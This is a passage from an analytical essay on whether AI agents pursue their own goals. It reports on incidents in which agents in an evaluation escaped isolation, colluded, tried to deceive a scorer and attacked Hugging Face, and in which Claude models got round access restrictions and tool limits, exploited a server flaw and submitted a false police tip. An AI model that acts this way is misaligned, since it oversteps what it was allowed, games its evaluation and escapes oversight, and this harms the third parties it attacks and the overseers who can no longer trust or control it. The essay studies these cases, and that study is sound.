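Real incidents are poor experiments, but some contain rough versions of the same tests. The richest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The instructions said any other method would fail. But the evaluation's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into in the specified way, which they hadn't intended.

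About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They also came to believe, from a paper about the evaluation, that a scorer would examine the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting the flags improperly. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

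A system that had only learned to find and submit flags would have had no use for any of this. The agents' choices changed with what they expected a flag to achieve, as in a contingency test. Their interest in Hugging Face fits this explanation, since they seem to have wanted information about the scorer more than solutions to tasks that many of them already thought impossible.

One agent's reasoning resembles a calculation of expected utility. It considered tampering with the scoring process, estimated that this would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20 per cent, and decided against it. Another agent, which coordinated much of the work, hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the programs it had to break into. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. A consequentialist would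 do the same, but the agent's run ended soon afterwards, and METR couldn't rule out that it had simply run out of budget.

The agents' most important mistake was believing that OpenAI was checking their records. It wasn't, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they had generated on the first night. More accurate beliefs would have made them better at getting the score they wanted, and might have left them with no reason to attack anyone. Improving one capacity in a misaligned agent doesn't always make it more harmful.

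It is harder to say what the agents' goal was. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag, which should have made their own score a poor reason to keep working. Some still hoped to erase the evidence. But others risked their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some left scripts that would report on the scorer only after their own runs had finished. An agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing from such a script. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents.

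The group could also pursue an aim for longer than its members could. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent then directed hundreds of others. When a technical fault reset an agent's memory, its messages remained on the board. Scoring each agent separately for planning and goal stability would therefore have underestimated what they could do together. Measuring efficacy only at the start would also have underestimated it, because the agents later gained more access.

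*Agentic Cognitive Depth* recommends giving agents unsolvable tasks to test whether they know their own limits. These agents would have done well on that part of the test, since many correctly concluded that their tasks were impossible. That conclusion gave them a reason to cheat rather than stop, because their goal didn't include accepting an honest failure.

This case calls for caution for several reasons. The agents studied were the ones that found the message boards, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they may not be typical. METR relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read roughly 1,300 very long records. The same model powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR warned that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators had no access to the research model that powered the other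 95 per cent or so. They also couldn't rerun an agent after telling it that nobody would check its record, which would have properly tested what its actions depended on.

Still, the case is hard to reconcile with Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 observation that language models' unexpected behaviour almost never came from a clear goal other than their instructions. Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but worked towards a passing score for days anyway.

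### Restrictions and ambiguous instructions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases involving its Claude models. In some, Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

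The model's use of a link-shortening service looks consequentialist because, when one route to a page was closed, the model found another route to it. An outcome test would be to give the model the page's contents another way and see whether it still tried to fetch the page.

The form is harder to explain this way. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a message about a homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty. It isn't obvious what goal a false tip would serve. The model may have filled in the form because people usually fill in forms, or it may have believed that the site was only a test. Filling it in out of habit would be closer to the behaviour of the rat that had earned 500 pellets, and to the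 aimless errors Sohl-Dickstein had in mind. A list of unintended actions can therefore include both planning and habit, and counting the incidents wouldn't show how much of each there was.

Even a successful workaround doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own. Suppose an assistant's only aim is to follow instructions, and a user asks it for every annual report on a company's website. The site blocks it after the tenth download, and the instruction leaves unclear whether to treat the block as a rule or a technical fault. If the assistant treats it as a fault, it will try one route after another, and an observer may conclude that it is determined to get the reports. If it makes the same interpretation every time, the apparent goal will look stable across hundreds of attempts, and any resulting mistakes will count as bias, not error-incoherence. If it sometimes treats the block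 as a rule, its goal will look unstable, even though it has been trying to follow the same instruction throughout.

The user could separate these explanations by adding that the limit is deliberate and matters more than finishing the job. An assistant only trying to follow instructions should then stop at ten reports, while one set on getting the reports should keep looking for a way around the limit. Researchers used this method to find that much of the apparent resistance to shutdown came from unclear instructions.

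Ambiguity explains less in the OpenAI case, because the instructions ruled out other methods and the agents discussed this at length, but it may explain some of their cooperation. METR notes that agents on the message board may have taken requests from their peers as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. An agent that joined the attack for this reason might have had no stake in the scoring. An experimenter could test this by giving new agents the same request while varying whether the sender is a peer, a user or a stranger, and whether the attack would help anyone pass. If an agent's answer depended on the sender but not on whether the attack would help, it would be following instructions.
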